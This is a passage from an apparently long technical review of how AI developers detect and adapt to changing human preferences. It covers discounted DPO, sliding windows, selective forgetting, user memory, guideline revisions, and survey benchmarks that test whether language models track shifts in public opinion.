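If B is 2, d is 8 and T is 100, the square root is 0.05 and γ is 0.95, so a choice loses half its weight after about 13.5 steps. Raising B to 8 lowers γ to 0.90 and the half-life to 6.6 steps. A larger d raises γ, because estimating more numbers requires keeping more data. The formula requires B, but a developer can only guess how much people's preferences have moved.

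### How non-stationary DPO performed

The guess for γ may not need to be very good. Son and colleagues ran a small simulation with eight parameters and 100 time steps, in which preferences shifted gradually during the middle third. Accuracy on new comparisons stayed above 80 percent for γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

Son and colleagues then trained a language model, Llama-2-7B, on data in which one country's opinions slowly became another's. The data came from a survey of opinions on global issues, and they kept only answers whose popularity in the two countries differed by at least 20 percentage points. The recorded choices followed American opinion in the first third of the steps, a blend of the two countries' opinions in the middle third, and German, Japanese or Brazilian opinion in the last third. On questions the model hadn't seen, non-stationary DPO predicted the second country's preferences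 with more than 60 percent accuracy, compared with about 55 percent for ordinary DPO.

Adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO gave no meaningful improvement. Nothing in the training forces the model to rely on the date, even though the date is in principle enough to separate old preferences from new ones. The test also used a later date than any in the training data, so the model would have had to infer that the most recent choices were the best guide.

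Non-stationary DPO gained the most when preferences changed abruptly. Son and colleagues labelled comparisons with one reward model up to a certain step and with a different one after it. When the switch came late and reversed most of the labels, non-stationary DPO was up to 20 points more accurate. The two methods did about equally well when the switch reversed 70 percent of the labels or fewer, and when there was no switch. Discounting therefore didn't reduce accuracy in this test, which had 10,000 comparisons, but it would in a model of one person built from a few dozen answers.

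These results probably overstate how well the method works. In another dataset, where the labels switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the step where the switch happened, which a developer wouldn't know. All the drift was simulated, and Llama-2-7B dates from 2023. The difference between American and Brazilian opinion may also be quite unlike the change in American opinion over ten years.

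*WASP* (2026) used real users' histories to test how well a language model predicts a user's text when given other text by the same user. The most recent text helped most and the oldest helped least. The oldest text kept about half of the recent text's advantage over a stranger's text in one dataset, and only 7 percent in the other. This supports giving recent evidence more weight, though some of the decline occurs because people move on to new subjects, not because their preferences change.

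Non-stationary DPO corrects for drift only up to the end of the data, so the model still needs retraining later.

### Sliding windows and periodic retraining

A sliding window is a simpler way to remove old data's influence. The developer uses only the most recent data and gives all of it equal weight. In the email example, a window of 39 answers gives an estimate as noisy as a discount factor of 0.95 does. The discounted estimate responds faster at first, but the window finishes adjusting sooner. Fourteen answers after the user's change of mind, the discounted estimate is 49 percent and the window's is 61 percent. After 39 answers, the window contains nothing from before the change and its estimate is 10 percent, while the discounted estimate is still 21 percent.

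Windows are more sensitive to their setting. In the simulation by Son and colleagues, a window worked best at 33 steps, exactly the number of steps since preferences had settled. Longer windows were less accurate because they included conflicting choices. A ten-step window eventually became about as accurate as the best one but learned more slowly because it used so little data. Windows also delete all older data, including the only data on rare decisions. If someone plans one long holiday a year, an assistant with a three-month window will usually have no data on how they like to travel.

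Periodic retraining is a common alternative, but it only helps if old data lose influence. Refitting the email assistant to all 1,100 answers would produce 83 percent again. Suppose a company retrains every six months on the previous six months of choices. The average choice is three months old on the day of training and nine months old just before the next retraining. Retraining every month on the previous month's choices would cut these ages to two weeks and six weeks, but each model would have a sixth of the data, and the company would pay for six times as many training runs.

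### Forgetting only what has changed

Discounts and windows usually reduce the influence of old data at the same rate for every preference and every user. But a person who starts wanting longer answers still cares whether they are true, and in a large system most users may not have changed at all. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes a way to forget old data selectively. Its program chooses one of several ready-made chatbot answers for each user and receives a rating only for the answer it chose. The program has about 100,000 parameters and does not change the language models.

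The program turns each combination of user and answer into a list of 128 numbers, g, from which it predicts the rating. It also calculates how uncertain that prediction is:

σ = √(gᵀA⁻¹g)

The matrix A grows with every rating, so σ is small for cases similar to those the program has often seen rated. In the standard version of this method, σ can only shrink, so a program that has learned from many ratings that a user likes short answers will stay confident of this after the user's preference changes.

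PEARL keeps a running average of its recent errors for each user:

new average error = 0.3 × old average error + 0.7 × latest error

It then chooses the answer with the highest value of

predicted rating + 4 × average error × σ

When the program predicts a user's ratings well, the second term is close to zero and the program picks the answer it expects the user to like most. If its recent predictions for that user have been wrong, it tries answers it knows less about. Ratings run from 0 to 1. If the average error is 0.1 and the next prediction is off by 0.6, the average jumps to 0.45.

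When an error is larger than that user's average, PEARL raises the uncertainty only for cases like the one it got wrong, in proportion to the square of the error. In the simplest case, where the program has seen 100 ratings of one kind, an error of 0.6 leaves it about as uncertain as it would be after 73. Uncertainty never rises above its starting level. If five of the 128 directions have changed, forgetting equally in all 128 would add about 25 times as much uncertainty as selective forgetting for the same recovery, provided the program was about equally uncertain in each direction.

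Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the program on PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings from 1,500 people. After training on half of each person's data, they reversed some users' ratings, so that the best answer became the worst. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers after ten passes through the data.

| Users reversed | PEARL | PEARL without selective forgetting | Always choosing the predicted favourite | Model never updated | Random choice |
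|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

When three quarters of the users had reversed preferences, the model that never updated did worse than random choice. So an outdated preference model can be worse than having no model between retrainings.

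Methods that applied the same forgetting to every user did poorly. When half the users' preferences were reversed, the best sliding window scored 0.560, a mild discount on the program's confidence scored 0.614, a stronger discount scored 0.581, and resetting all the uncertainty whenever average error rose too high scored 0.621. Discounting had done well for Son and colleagues, but in their data everyone's preferences changed together, and there were plenty of comparisons. Here half the users hadn't changed, and each had contributed about three usable conversations. A window of 1,000 ratings shared among 1,500 people holds less than one rating per person, which is probably part of why it did so badly. A system with individual models should therefore measure the age of the data separately for each person instead of using one window for everyone.

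The case for PEARL itself is weaker than it looks in the table. Real users rate an answer once, so the first pass through the data is closest to ordinary use. On that pass, when 25 percent of users had reversed their preferences, PEARL was 1.3 points behind the program that always picked the predicted favourite. The two were statistically tied at 50 percent, and PEARL led only at 75 percent, by 4.7 points. When preferences changed gradually instead of overnight, selective forgetting added only 0.2 points by the end. The reversals also changed all of the affected users' preferences, so the test didn't cover partial changes, such as a person who starts to want longer answers but still wants true ones.

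A program that reacts to a single surprising rating will also react to careless ones, and PRISM contains some. PEARL raised its uncertainty in about 40 percent of interactions. Raising uncertainty is safer than rewriting the user's preferences because it only makes the program try other answers for a while, but users whose preferences haven't changed will see some worse answers.

Sometimes the only way to detect that a person's preferences have changed is to offer options other than the predicted favourite. In a simulation with ten users and ten fixed options, in which everyone's tastes completely reversed, the program that always chose the predicted favourite scored 0.711, random choice scored 0.776 and PEARL scored 0.848. The first program kept offering the old favourite and learned nothing about the other nine options. Weighting recent data more heavily can't fix this, because the recent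 data don't cover those options.

### Updating a memory instead of the model

An assistant can also follow a change in preferences without any training. Developers give it a memory, which stores notes about the user as text and adds some of them to the language model's prompt. If a user writes "stop asking me before you archive newsletters", that one sentence can be enough for the assistant to stop asking in the next session. A reward model would need many recorded choices to learn the same thing.

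When a user's preference seems to change, it is hard to decide what to do with the old note. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *HabitusMem* that overwriting it erases the difference between a preference that has changed and one the user has only asked the assistant to stop using. Keeping both notes leaves a contradiction, with nothing to show which is current. In their system, each note records a claim, the evidence for it, the situations it applies to, and whether it is active, superseded by a later preference, or retracted. For example, a note about ordering oat milk can apply to only one delivery, and a note that the user loves spicy food can stay on record, marked as retracted in message 61, so that it no longer guides the choice of restaurant.

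Lu and colleagues also describe how an ideal memory would update. Before each new piece of evidence, it would allow for the chance that the preference has changed since the last one, then weigh the evidence by how likely it is under each possible preference. Suppose an assistant is 95 percent sure that a traveller prefers window seats, the chance of a real change between trips is 2 percent, and travellers pick the seat they like less 15 percent of the time. One aisle booking lowers the assistant's confidence in the window preference to 71 percent, a second to 29 percent and a third to 7 percent. Unlike a fixed discount, this method accounts for both the noise and the rate of change, but someone has to estimate both.

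HabitusMem uses a language model with nine billion parameters to read the user's history and write the notes from scratch whenever the history or the request changes, rather than computing these probabilities. It did better than the other memory systems on two benchmarks. In one of them, any history too long for the model's input would be cut from the end, removing the most recent changes. *EvoMemState* (2026) gives an example of another system that keeps old preferences on file. When a user asked for futuristic electronic sounds for a new track, the assistant recommended suitable tools and set aside the sample library the user had worked with before.

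Tests over longer periods are less encouraging. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of preferences about how an assistant should behave, such as how much it explains and whether it asks before acting. The benchmark simulates four users, based on disguised television characters, over 99 sessions covering four months. Each user has 14 preferences at work and 14 in private life, and mostly reveals them by reacting to what the assistant does. Five of each user's preferences change after an event. For example, a user might start wanting the assistant to ask for confirmation after it sends a message too early.

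Li and colleagues counted a changed preference as tracked only if the assistant chose correctly both before and after the change. They tested four language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and averaged the results:

| What the assistant had | Changed preferences tracked |
|---|---|
| No memory | 11.2% |
| Three systems that search stored notes or messages | 10.8% to 15.0% |
| A summary file that it read in full every time | 25.4% |
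| The correct preference, given to it directly | 98.3% |

Even 25.4 percent is a poor result. An assistant choosing at random would be right about 45 percent of the time on a single preference, so it would be right both before and after a change about 20 percent of the time. Assistants without memory scored lower than that because they tended to repeat the same default choice, which can't be right both times.

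The search systems failed mainly because they didn't find the right note. Li and colleagues checked 334 cases and found a relevant preference in the model's input in only seven. In one case, the search retrieved a reminder the assistant had sent unprompted but not the user's objection to it, and the assistant kept sending reminders. The summary file avoided this problem because the model always read all of it, but assistants that used it applied preferences from private life at work, or the reverse, and were worse at keeping the two apart than assistants with no memory. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) lists related problems that other benchmarks test for, including irrelevant personal touches and flattery based on what the assistant remembers.

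The 98.3 percent suggests that these models can choose correctly when they have the current preference in front of them. A short list that users can read and edit would give the models the preferences users think to write down. But it wouldn't always change how the assistant writes. For the five hardest settings, which included terse answers and hidden reasoning, assistants that had chosen correctly followed the setting in only 60 percent of cases. Most wrong choices also matched what the model did without any memory. A note in the prompt has to counteract behavior learned in training, so a memory works less well the further a user's wishes have moved from the preferences that shaped the model.

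### Revising written guidelines

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave, and they can revise a written rule without first collecting thousands of comparisons.

The fastest way to update a model's behavior is to change its system prompt, the instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation, because a new instruction takes effect at once. An analysis in Lawfare gives an example from Claude Opus 4.5, whose prompt included an instruction to avoid bullet points and headers for users who ask for minimal formatting. Anthropic publishes these prompts, while other companies keep theirs private.

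Longer documents, like Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), set out the principles behind such instructions. On the document's web page, as it stood in late November 2026, Anthropic called it "the final authority on our vision for Claude". The company aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. A revision changes a model's behaviour only once Anthropic has trained a model on it. Comparisons that raters made under the old text may conflict with the new one, in which case the developer has to relabel or drop them.

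Anthropic expects to keep revising Claude's constitution. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* describes it as a living document and reports that the company asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback. Lawfare leaves open whether outside reviewers will get any real authority to amend the text, beyond giving feedback.

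OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, quoted in Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, OpenAI promises that the document will be "continuously updated based on feedback" and on lessons from serving users around the world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August 18, 2026 update that clarified what kinds of relationship with an assistant are appropriate for teenagers and how a model should handle false premises. The update also added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and removed outdated guidance for models from before the reasoning era. The notes don't tie any of these changes to a measured shift in what users want, and the deleted guidance was out of date because the models had changed.

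Public input is still limited. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it wants AI that more people can "help shape". When it released an earlier version of the Spec, it described pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. Their views led to some changes, but OpenAI said the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. A random sample of 1,000 people would be enough to estimate average public opinion on a rule to within about three percentage points. To detect drift, OpenAI would also have to ask a comparable sample the same questions every year or so.

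### Matching the method to the change

A developer can combine these methods. For example, it might give old comparisons less weight in training, keep a memory for each user, and revise its guidelines when a shared norm changes.

| Method | Change it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of all data | Little or no change | Adapts more slowly as data accumulate |
| Discounting | Gradual drift, or a sudden change that affects most people | Adds noise, forgets things that are still true, and requires a guess at the rate of change |
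| Sliding window | A sudden change followed by a stable period | Mixes old and new preferences if too long, and loses rare decisions if too short |
| Periodic retraining | Slow change across a population | Goes out of date between training runs, and repeats old preferences if old data keep their full weight |
| Selective forgetting | A sudden change in some users | Reacts to careless ratings, and needs repeated feedback from each user |
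| Memory | A change that one person states clearly | The assistant misses the note, applies it in the wrong setting, or falls back on habits from training |
| Written guidelines | A change in a shared norm that people can put into words | Developers overlook the change, or decide on it with little input from the people affected |

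## Testing whether a language model keeps up with society

Before updating a model, a developer needs to know whether it is out of date. The developer can ask a single user again, but for a whole society the best available check is a survey that has repeated the same questions with new samples of people for decades. The World Values Survey has completed seven waves since 1981, with questions on subjects such as religion, trust and the roles of men and women. The International Social Survey Programme repeats each of its topics about once a decade.

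The developer picks a question, a country and two survey years, and has the language model predict what percentage of people gave each answer in each year. The model gets the level right if each prediction is close to that year's survey result, and it gets the change right if the difference between its two predictions matches the difference between the two survey results. A model can get the level right for one year and still get the change wrong.

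Asking a model for percentages works better than having it play one respondent after another. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, tried both methods with GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions and 20 groups of Americans. The percentages were closer to people's real answers in 77 percent of cases. When the model played individuals, its answers varied too little.

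### Measuring the level and the change

Survey answers usually have an order, so a good measure should count a move from "very good" to "fairly good" as smaller than a move to "very bad". The normalised Wasserstein distance does this. For two distributions p and q over K equally spaced answers, it is

W(p, q) = (|F_p(1) − F_q(1)| + … + |F_p(K − 1) − F_q(K − 1)|) / (K − 1)

Here F_p(j) is the share of people in p who chose answer j or an earlier one. W is the average distance that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other, as a fraction of the scale's length. W is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when everyone in p is at one end of the scale and everyone in q is at the other.

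*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from Bangladesh, where people rated army rule as a good or bad way to govern the country. The last column shows the predictions of an invented model, which are the same for both years.

| Answer | 1996 survey | 2018 survey | Invented model, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very good | 1.0% | 13.1% | 12% |
| Fairly good | 5.8% | 25.9% | 26% |
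| Fairly bad | 23.1% | 22.2% | 24% |
| Very bad | 70.1% | 38.9% | 38% |

The first three cumulative shares, counting from the top, are 1.0, 6.8 and 29.9 percent in 1996, and 13.1, 39.0 and 61.2 percent in 2018. The differences are 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 points, which average 25.2. W is therefore 0.25, meaning that opinion moved by a quarter of the scale. The invented model is only 0.01 away from the 2018 survey, so it would score as excellent in a test on 2018 alone. But it is 0.25 away from the 1996 survey, and it predicts no change.

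A second invented model makes the same prediction for 2018 but predicts 8, 20, 26 and 46 percent for 1996. Its predicted change is 0.07, which is 29 percent of the real one. To check the direction of change, Saha and colleagues use cosine similarity to compare the differences between the two predictions with the differences between the two surveys. A value of 1 means the same pattern of change, 0 means no relation and −1 means the opposite pattern. The second model scores above 0.99, so it predicts the direction almost perfectly even though it greatly underestimates the size of the change.

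"Very bad" was the most common answer in both years, so a test that checked only the most common answer would have missed the change in Bangladesh. The most common answer stayed the same in 68 percent of the cases where the surveys showed more than a negligible shift.

### A largely static picture of culture

ChronoCulture, published in October 2026, contains 10,360 pairs of surveys like the one from Bangladesh, covering 408 questions in 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. Saha and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Llama-3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models. A model that knows little about a country will fail for reasons unrelated to change, so they first had each model predict the answers without being given a year. They kept the three quarters of cases in which that prediction came closest to at least one of the surveys.

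The table gives the range across the six models. The last two columns are medians and leave out pairs where the model predicted exactly the same answers for both years.

| Change between surveys (W) | Both years predicted to within 0.10 | Same prediction for both years | Size of predicted change relative to real change | Direction (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.03 | 54–80% | – | – | – |
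| 0.03 to 0.10 | 44–66% | 16–56% | 0.60–0.95 | 0.21–0.50 |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | 23–37% | 12–46% | 0.38–0.50 | 0.71–0.88 |
| 0.20 or more | 10–20% | 10–33% | 0.26–0.40 | 0.84–0.92 |

When opinion hardly changed, most models usually got both years right. When it changed a lot, they often got one year right but seldom both. For strong changes, they mostly predicted the right direction but less than half the size. For moderate changes, they predicted the direction poorly, so much of the change they predicted had little to do with what happened, even though the sizes looked more accurate. They also predicted noticeable change in 30 to 36 percent of the cases where the surveys showed almost none.

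Putting the year in the prompt made predictions better about as often as it made them worse, and the average effect was close to zero or slightly negative. Some of the negative effect came from the selection of cases, which favoured questions on which the model already did well without a year. For Llama, the loss from naming the older year nearly vanished when Saha and colleagues included every case. Naming the older year did help after the largest changes, cutting the error by 0.03 to 0.05 in all six models. Naming the newer year, which is the one that matters to a developer trying to update a model, gave no reliable gain.

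The models predicted the direction of large changes correctly 94 percent of the time on family questions, but only about half the time, no better than chance, on democracy, social inequality and work. In the World Values Survey, they were about equally accurate for Western countries and for the Middle East and North Africa when attitudes were stable. After large changes, they predicted both years correctly in 35 percent of Western cases and 16 percent of Middle Eastern and North African ones. A developer who tests only stable questions or only Western countries will therefore overestimate how well a model keeps up.

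### Closest to the latest survey, but still behind

An earlier result seems to conflict with this. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compared models with the last three waves of the World Values Survey, which ran from 2005 to 2022. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were both closest to the latest wave. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the human feedback used in training came from recent raters, and because the internet has more new text than old.

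This finding concerns the level of a model's predictions, and a model that never changes its prediction can still be closest to the newest survey, as the first invented model was. The finding is also narrow, since it rests on 75 questions, with six countries for GPT-5 and seven for DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues chose those countries by how well each model fitted them in the latest wave, which favours that wave in the comparison.

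Averaging across countries can hide where a model is out of date. Suppose a model is 0.12 from the new survey and 0.10 from the old one in each of two countries, and 0.05 from the new survey and 0.25 from the old one in a third. Its average distance is about 0.10 from the new surveys and 0.15 from the old ones, so it looks up to date even though it is closer to the old survey in two of the three countries.

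Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, found both patterns in the same data. They asked Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and GPT-5.5 ten questions about each of 40 countries. The answers place each country on a map with two axes, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. Among the 36 countries that had clearly moved on the map, the latest survey wave matched every model's answers best on average. But it was the closest wave for only 36 percent of those countries in Claude's answers, 42 percent in GPT's and about 57 percent in Gemini's and Qwen's.

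By this measure, the models lagged behind the latest survey by an average of 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude). Those figures probably overstate how out of date the models are. A model's answers can't be matched to a survey later than the latest one, so any error big enough to change the closest wave counts as lag. Claude's average lag was 0.97 waves, compared with about 1.2 if one of each country's waves were picked at random. The lag is therefore weak evidence that a model reflects a particular past year, and better evidence that it doesn't clearly separate the present from the past.

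Daryani and colleagues also tested whether the models correctly predicted when each country changed. Most countries in the data moved towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could get the direction right by moving every country that way. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the order of each model's predicted steps and compared them with the real steps again. If a model had the timing right, shuffling should make the match worse. Only Gemini's match got worse in every version of the test. Qwen came closest to predicting the full size of the change in countries that moved steadily, at 68 percent, but its predictions showed no sign of matching when the change happened.

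The models had even more trouble with reversals. Six countries, including India, Japan and Zimbabwe, had turned back sharply at some point, which gave the four models 24 chances in total to reproduce a reversal. They reproduced four, counting only sharp turns at least half as large as the real ones. Developers should be wary of a model that has learned a general story of modernisation, because it will appear accurate until a society departs from that pattern.

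### Election polls and a survey of security staff

Opinion about politicians can change within days. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used a record of questions put to language models almost daily during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Each model predicted what share of voters would tell an exit poll that they had a favourable opinion of a candidate. All nine model versions that answered about Kamala Harris overestimated her share. The median prediction was about 60 percent, some 10 to 15 points above the average of five polls, and GPT-4o predicted more than 80 percent. Errors for Donald Trump were mostly smaller and included both overestimates and underestimates.

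Many models repeated the same figure for Harris for days at a time, and GPT-4o gave a single figure for Trump throughout. This is expected of models without internet access, which cannot learn what happened last week. Models with web search changed their figures more often but were not consistently more accurate. The comparison is a little unfair to all the models because they were predicting a poll of voters after the election, while some of the real polls covered all adults months earlier. That difference is unlikely to explain an error as large as GPT-4o's.

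Language models are no better at tracking the opinions of specialists than those of voters. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and the much older GPT-3.5, on a yearly survey of people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. The models predicted the survey's results for eight years between 2017 and 2025. Each model gave much the same predictions every time it repeated the task, but they were far from the real answers in every year and didn't follow the changes between years. Consistency is therefore no evidence that a model's answers are up to date.

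### What these tests can't show

Surveys have errors too. Two of the polls that Parikh and colleagues used ran on the same five days in August 2024, one covering all adults and the other likely voters. The models' figures for Trump were too high compared with one poll and too low compared with the other, so the polls must have disagreed by well over ten points. Response rates to American telephone surveys also fell from over 35 percent in the 1990s to 6 percent in 2018. If the kind of person who still answers has changed, a survey can show a shift in opinion that never happened, and an accurate model would fail the test.

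Surveys are also slow. ChronoCulture's newest data are from 2022, because the eighth wave of the World Values Survey had not come out when Saha and colleagues wrote. A model that matched those data perfectly could still be four years out of date. National percentages can also hide changes, because opposite shifts in two groups may cancel out.

A model may score well because it memorised survey results during training. GPT-4o-mini's training data run to October 2023, seven months after the publication of the 2022 survey that Gong and colleagues used, and they accept that the data may have included summaries of the results. One check is to compare a model's scores on surveys from before and after its training data end. Giarimpampa and colleagues found no difference, but their models did so badly in all years that there was little success for memorisation to explain. Memorisation is mainly a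 worry when a model does well, so it doesn't undermine the poor results in ChronoCulture.

The most serious limit of survey tests is that a model can predict opinion without acting on it. An assistant may correctly predict that most people in a country now expect fathers to share the childcare, and still address its advice about school lunches to mothers. A model's advice may also reflect a change that the model fails to report, since a simple prompt doesn't always bring out the information it holds. Survey tests measure what a model can report about a society, so the developer also needs people's fresh choices between answers to find out whether a preference model is out of date.

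### When to test and when to update

Before release, the developer should test the model on past surveys for every country where it will have many users, scoring its predictions of both the level of opinion and the change between surveys. These predictions should be compared with a baseline that simply copies the previous survey's results. In the cases Saha and colleagues kept for Llama, copying the old survey would have come within 0.10 of the new one 77 percent of the time, while Llama's predictions did so 66 percent of the time. If a model does worse than this baseline, its developer should look up survey results instead of asking the model for them.

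After release, the developer can ask a new sample of people 20 or 30 of the same questions about once a year. These should include some on politics and the economy, where models did worst. Major events, such as a change of government or a court ruling on a disputed subject, justify an extra round of the questions they affect. Retraining cannot keep up with opinions that change within weeks, such as views of a candidate, so the assistant should consult current polls for those.

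In each round, raters should also make about 1,000 new choices between pairs of answers, using the prompts from a test set that dates from the time of training. Suppose the preference model predicted 70 percent of the old choices correctly and predicts 62 percent of the new ones. Chance would typically produce a difference of about 2 points between two sets of that size, so a drop of 8 points is a strong sign that the model is due for an update. Before updating it, the developer should check that the new raters are similar to the old ones and at least as consistent.

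The developer needs to know how much survey results can differ by chance. Saha and colleagues estimated this by repeatedly drawing two samples of 500 people from the same distribution. The distance between the samples was usually about 0.016, and for a typical question it exceeded 0.034 one time in twenty. Samples of 2,000 would halve both figures. Even with larger samples, asking 30 questions in 20 countries produces 600 comparisons, and about 30 of them would exceed the one-in-twenty threshold if nothing had changed. A single question above the threshold is a reason to ask it again. Stronger signs that the model is out of date are a shift that appears in two consecutive rounds while the model's prediction stays the same, or errors on several related questions that all lean towards the older survey.

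Before retraining, the developer can try changing the prompt. Liu and colleagues measured how closely eight models matched Chinese opinion, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The average was 0.836 when the prompt told the model to answer as someone from China, and 0.860 when it also contained real Chinese results for five questions. Writing the whole prompt in Chinese raised the average to 0.877. They tested this on a single survey wave, so adding recent results to the prompt may not correct an outdated prediction, but a developer can find out in an afternoon. If the predictions improve and the preference model still does badly on the fresh choices, the preference model needs retraining on newer choices.

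## Predicting what people will want

Retraining updates a preference model only as far as its newest data, but some decisions have effects for years afterward. A city that builds a school this year will probably still be using it in 2070, and a company may spend two years building a feature that few of its users want yet. People who make such decisions need some idea of future preferences, which nobody has data on yet.

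### Next choices, future opinion and considered wishes

People sometimes use "predicting preferences" to describe several kinds of prediction, each of which needs different evidence to check it. A grocery-ordering assistant may predict that a shopper called Dana will buy chicken on Friday. A food company may forecast that a fifth of the country will be vegetarian in 2045. A philosopher may ask whether Dana would still buy chicken after visiting a poultry farm and thinking about it for a month.

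A developer can check the prediction about Dana against Friday's order within days, and an assistant makes enough such predictions for the developer to measure how often it is wrong. Nobody can check the forecast about the country until a survey in 2045. In the meantime, researchers can hide recent surveys from a model and test whether it predicts them from older ones, which shows how well the method would have worked in the past. The answer to the philosopher's question is the hardest to check, because even if somebody took Dana to the farm, her response might depend on who showed her round.

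What a person will choose, what they will want later, and what they would want on reflection can conflict. A man who has just discovered online betting may place a bet on Friday, want to bet more next year, and wish on reflection that he had never started. An accurate forecast of his future choices would be a poor guide to what he would want on reflection.

### Forecasting one person's answers

*A Dynamic, Ordinal Gaussian Process Item Response Theoretic Model* (Chen, Montgomery and Garnett, 2025) forecasts Americans' answers to a monthly survey about the economy, saving and spending. The model gives each person a hidden score for every month, here for economic confidence, and learns how that score relates to the person's answer to each question.

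Suppose a question asks whether the economy is getting worse, staying the same or getting better. The model converts a person's score into a position f on a line, which two cut-offs, b₁ and b₂, divide into the three answers:

P(worse) = Φ(b₁ − f)

P(same) = Φ(b₂ − f) − Φ(b₁ − f)

P(better) = 1 − Φ(b₂ − f)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from a standard normal distribution falls below z. If the cut-offs are −1 and 1 and the person's position is 0.5, the model assigns a probability of 7 percent to "worse", 62 percent to "same" and 31 percent to "better".

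To forecast, the model also needs an assumption about how scores change over time. Chen and colleagues assume that scores vary smoothly around an average. With their settings, a person's score correlates at 0.99 with their score one month later, 0.83 at six months and 0.52 at a year. If someone is 2 points above average in December, the model, without other evidence, forecasts that they will be 1.99 points above it in January, 1.66 in June and 1.05 the following December. Far enough ahead, it forecasts the same average for everyone, which fits poorly with Kiley and Vaisey's finding that people tend to return to a level of their own.

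The model was trained on answers given between 2014 and 2017 and then forecast answers for 2018. It predicted the right answer 59.7 percent of the time one month ahead, 66.5 percent six months ahead and 57.2 percent twelve months ahead. A comparison model, in which scores drift at random from their last values, was right 57.3, 60.4 and 53.8 percent of the time. Both were most accurate at six months, so some months must have been easier to predict than others.

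Chen and colleagues didn't compare these figures with the simplest forecast, that people will repeat their latest answer, so it is unclear how much the model adds. They also used other people's answers to learn how each question works. If those included answers from 2018, the test was easier than a real forecast. A smooth curve also can't predict events. Republicans' confidence rose slightly around Donald Trump's election in 2016, a change that no one could have predicted from their earlier answers.

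### Forecasting a country's answers

*AI-Augmented Surveys* (Kim and Lee, 2023) uses the answers of 68,846 Americans to 3,699 questions in the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. Kim and Lee reduced every answer to yes or no. A language model turns the wording of each question into a list of 50 numbers. Training produces another list of 50 for each respondent and one for each survey year, and a small network combines the three lists to predict whether that person said yes. A weighted average of the predictions for individual respondents gives the prediction for the country.

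To test the method, the researchers hid all the answers to certain questions in certain years. In the forecasting test, the hidden year came after every year for which the model had seen answers to that question. Its predictions of the national share of people giving an answer were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 points when the hidden year fell between two known ones. Accuracy fell only slightly when the hidden year was eight or more years after the last known one. For example, in the 1990s the survey stopped asking about bussing Black and white children to each other's schools. The model's prediction for 2019 was close to what Gallup found when it asked a very similar question that year.

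This is easier than forecasting the future, because the model had already seen other answers from the hidden year. To predict what people in 2018 thought of gay marriage, it could use what the same people said in 2018 about religion or abortion. A forecast made today for 2035 would have no answers from 2035 to use. The model also relied much more on the respondents' other answers than on the survey year. It scored 0.857 for hidden years at ranking people who said yes above people who said no, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the numbers for the survey years lowered the score only to 0.849, while scrambling the numbers for the respondents lowered it to 0.720.

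For questions with a long history, fitting a curve to past results works about as well as the language-model method. Across all the hidden years, the best simple regression on the date was off by 3.0 points on the questions it could handle, and the language-model method was off by 3.8 points on the full set. The language-model method did better when only two earlier or later results were available, with an error of 4.7 points against 5.5 for regression. It could also predict from a single result, which is too little data to fit a line.

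Both approaches need somebody to have asked the question before. When Kim and Lee removed questions from the data, the predictions for them came within 5 points of the truth only 17.5 percent of the time. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, got better predictions for unfamiliar questions by training language models on past surveys, but they tested new topics rather than later years. Many preferences that matter to an AI developer, such as how much an agent may spend without asking, have almost no past data to learn from.

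*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) recommends using real survey answers to correct a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 60 percent of a large population supports a policy. It predicts 58 percent for the 1,000 people in a new survey, but only 52 percent of them support the policy. The prediction was 6 points too high for the people surveyed, so the corrected estimate for the population is 54 percent. Developers can't correct a forecast for 2035 this way until 2035, but they can make the same comparison each year to see whether the forecast is going wrong.

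### Nine centuries of text

Some researchers want to forecast preferences much further ahead for a moral reason. An AI assistant trained on the preferences of 1700 would have treated slavery as normal and might have helped keep it that way. Present views probably include mistakes too, and an assistant trained on those views will repeat the mistakes to its users. For this reason, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym*, a benchmark for methods that learn from how values change.

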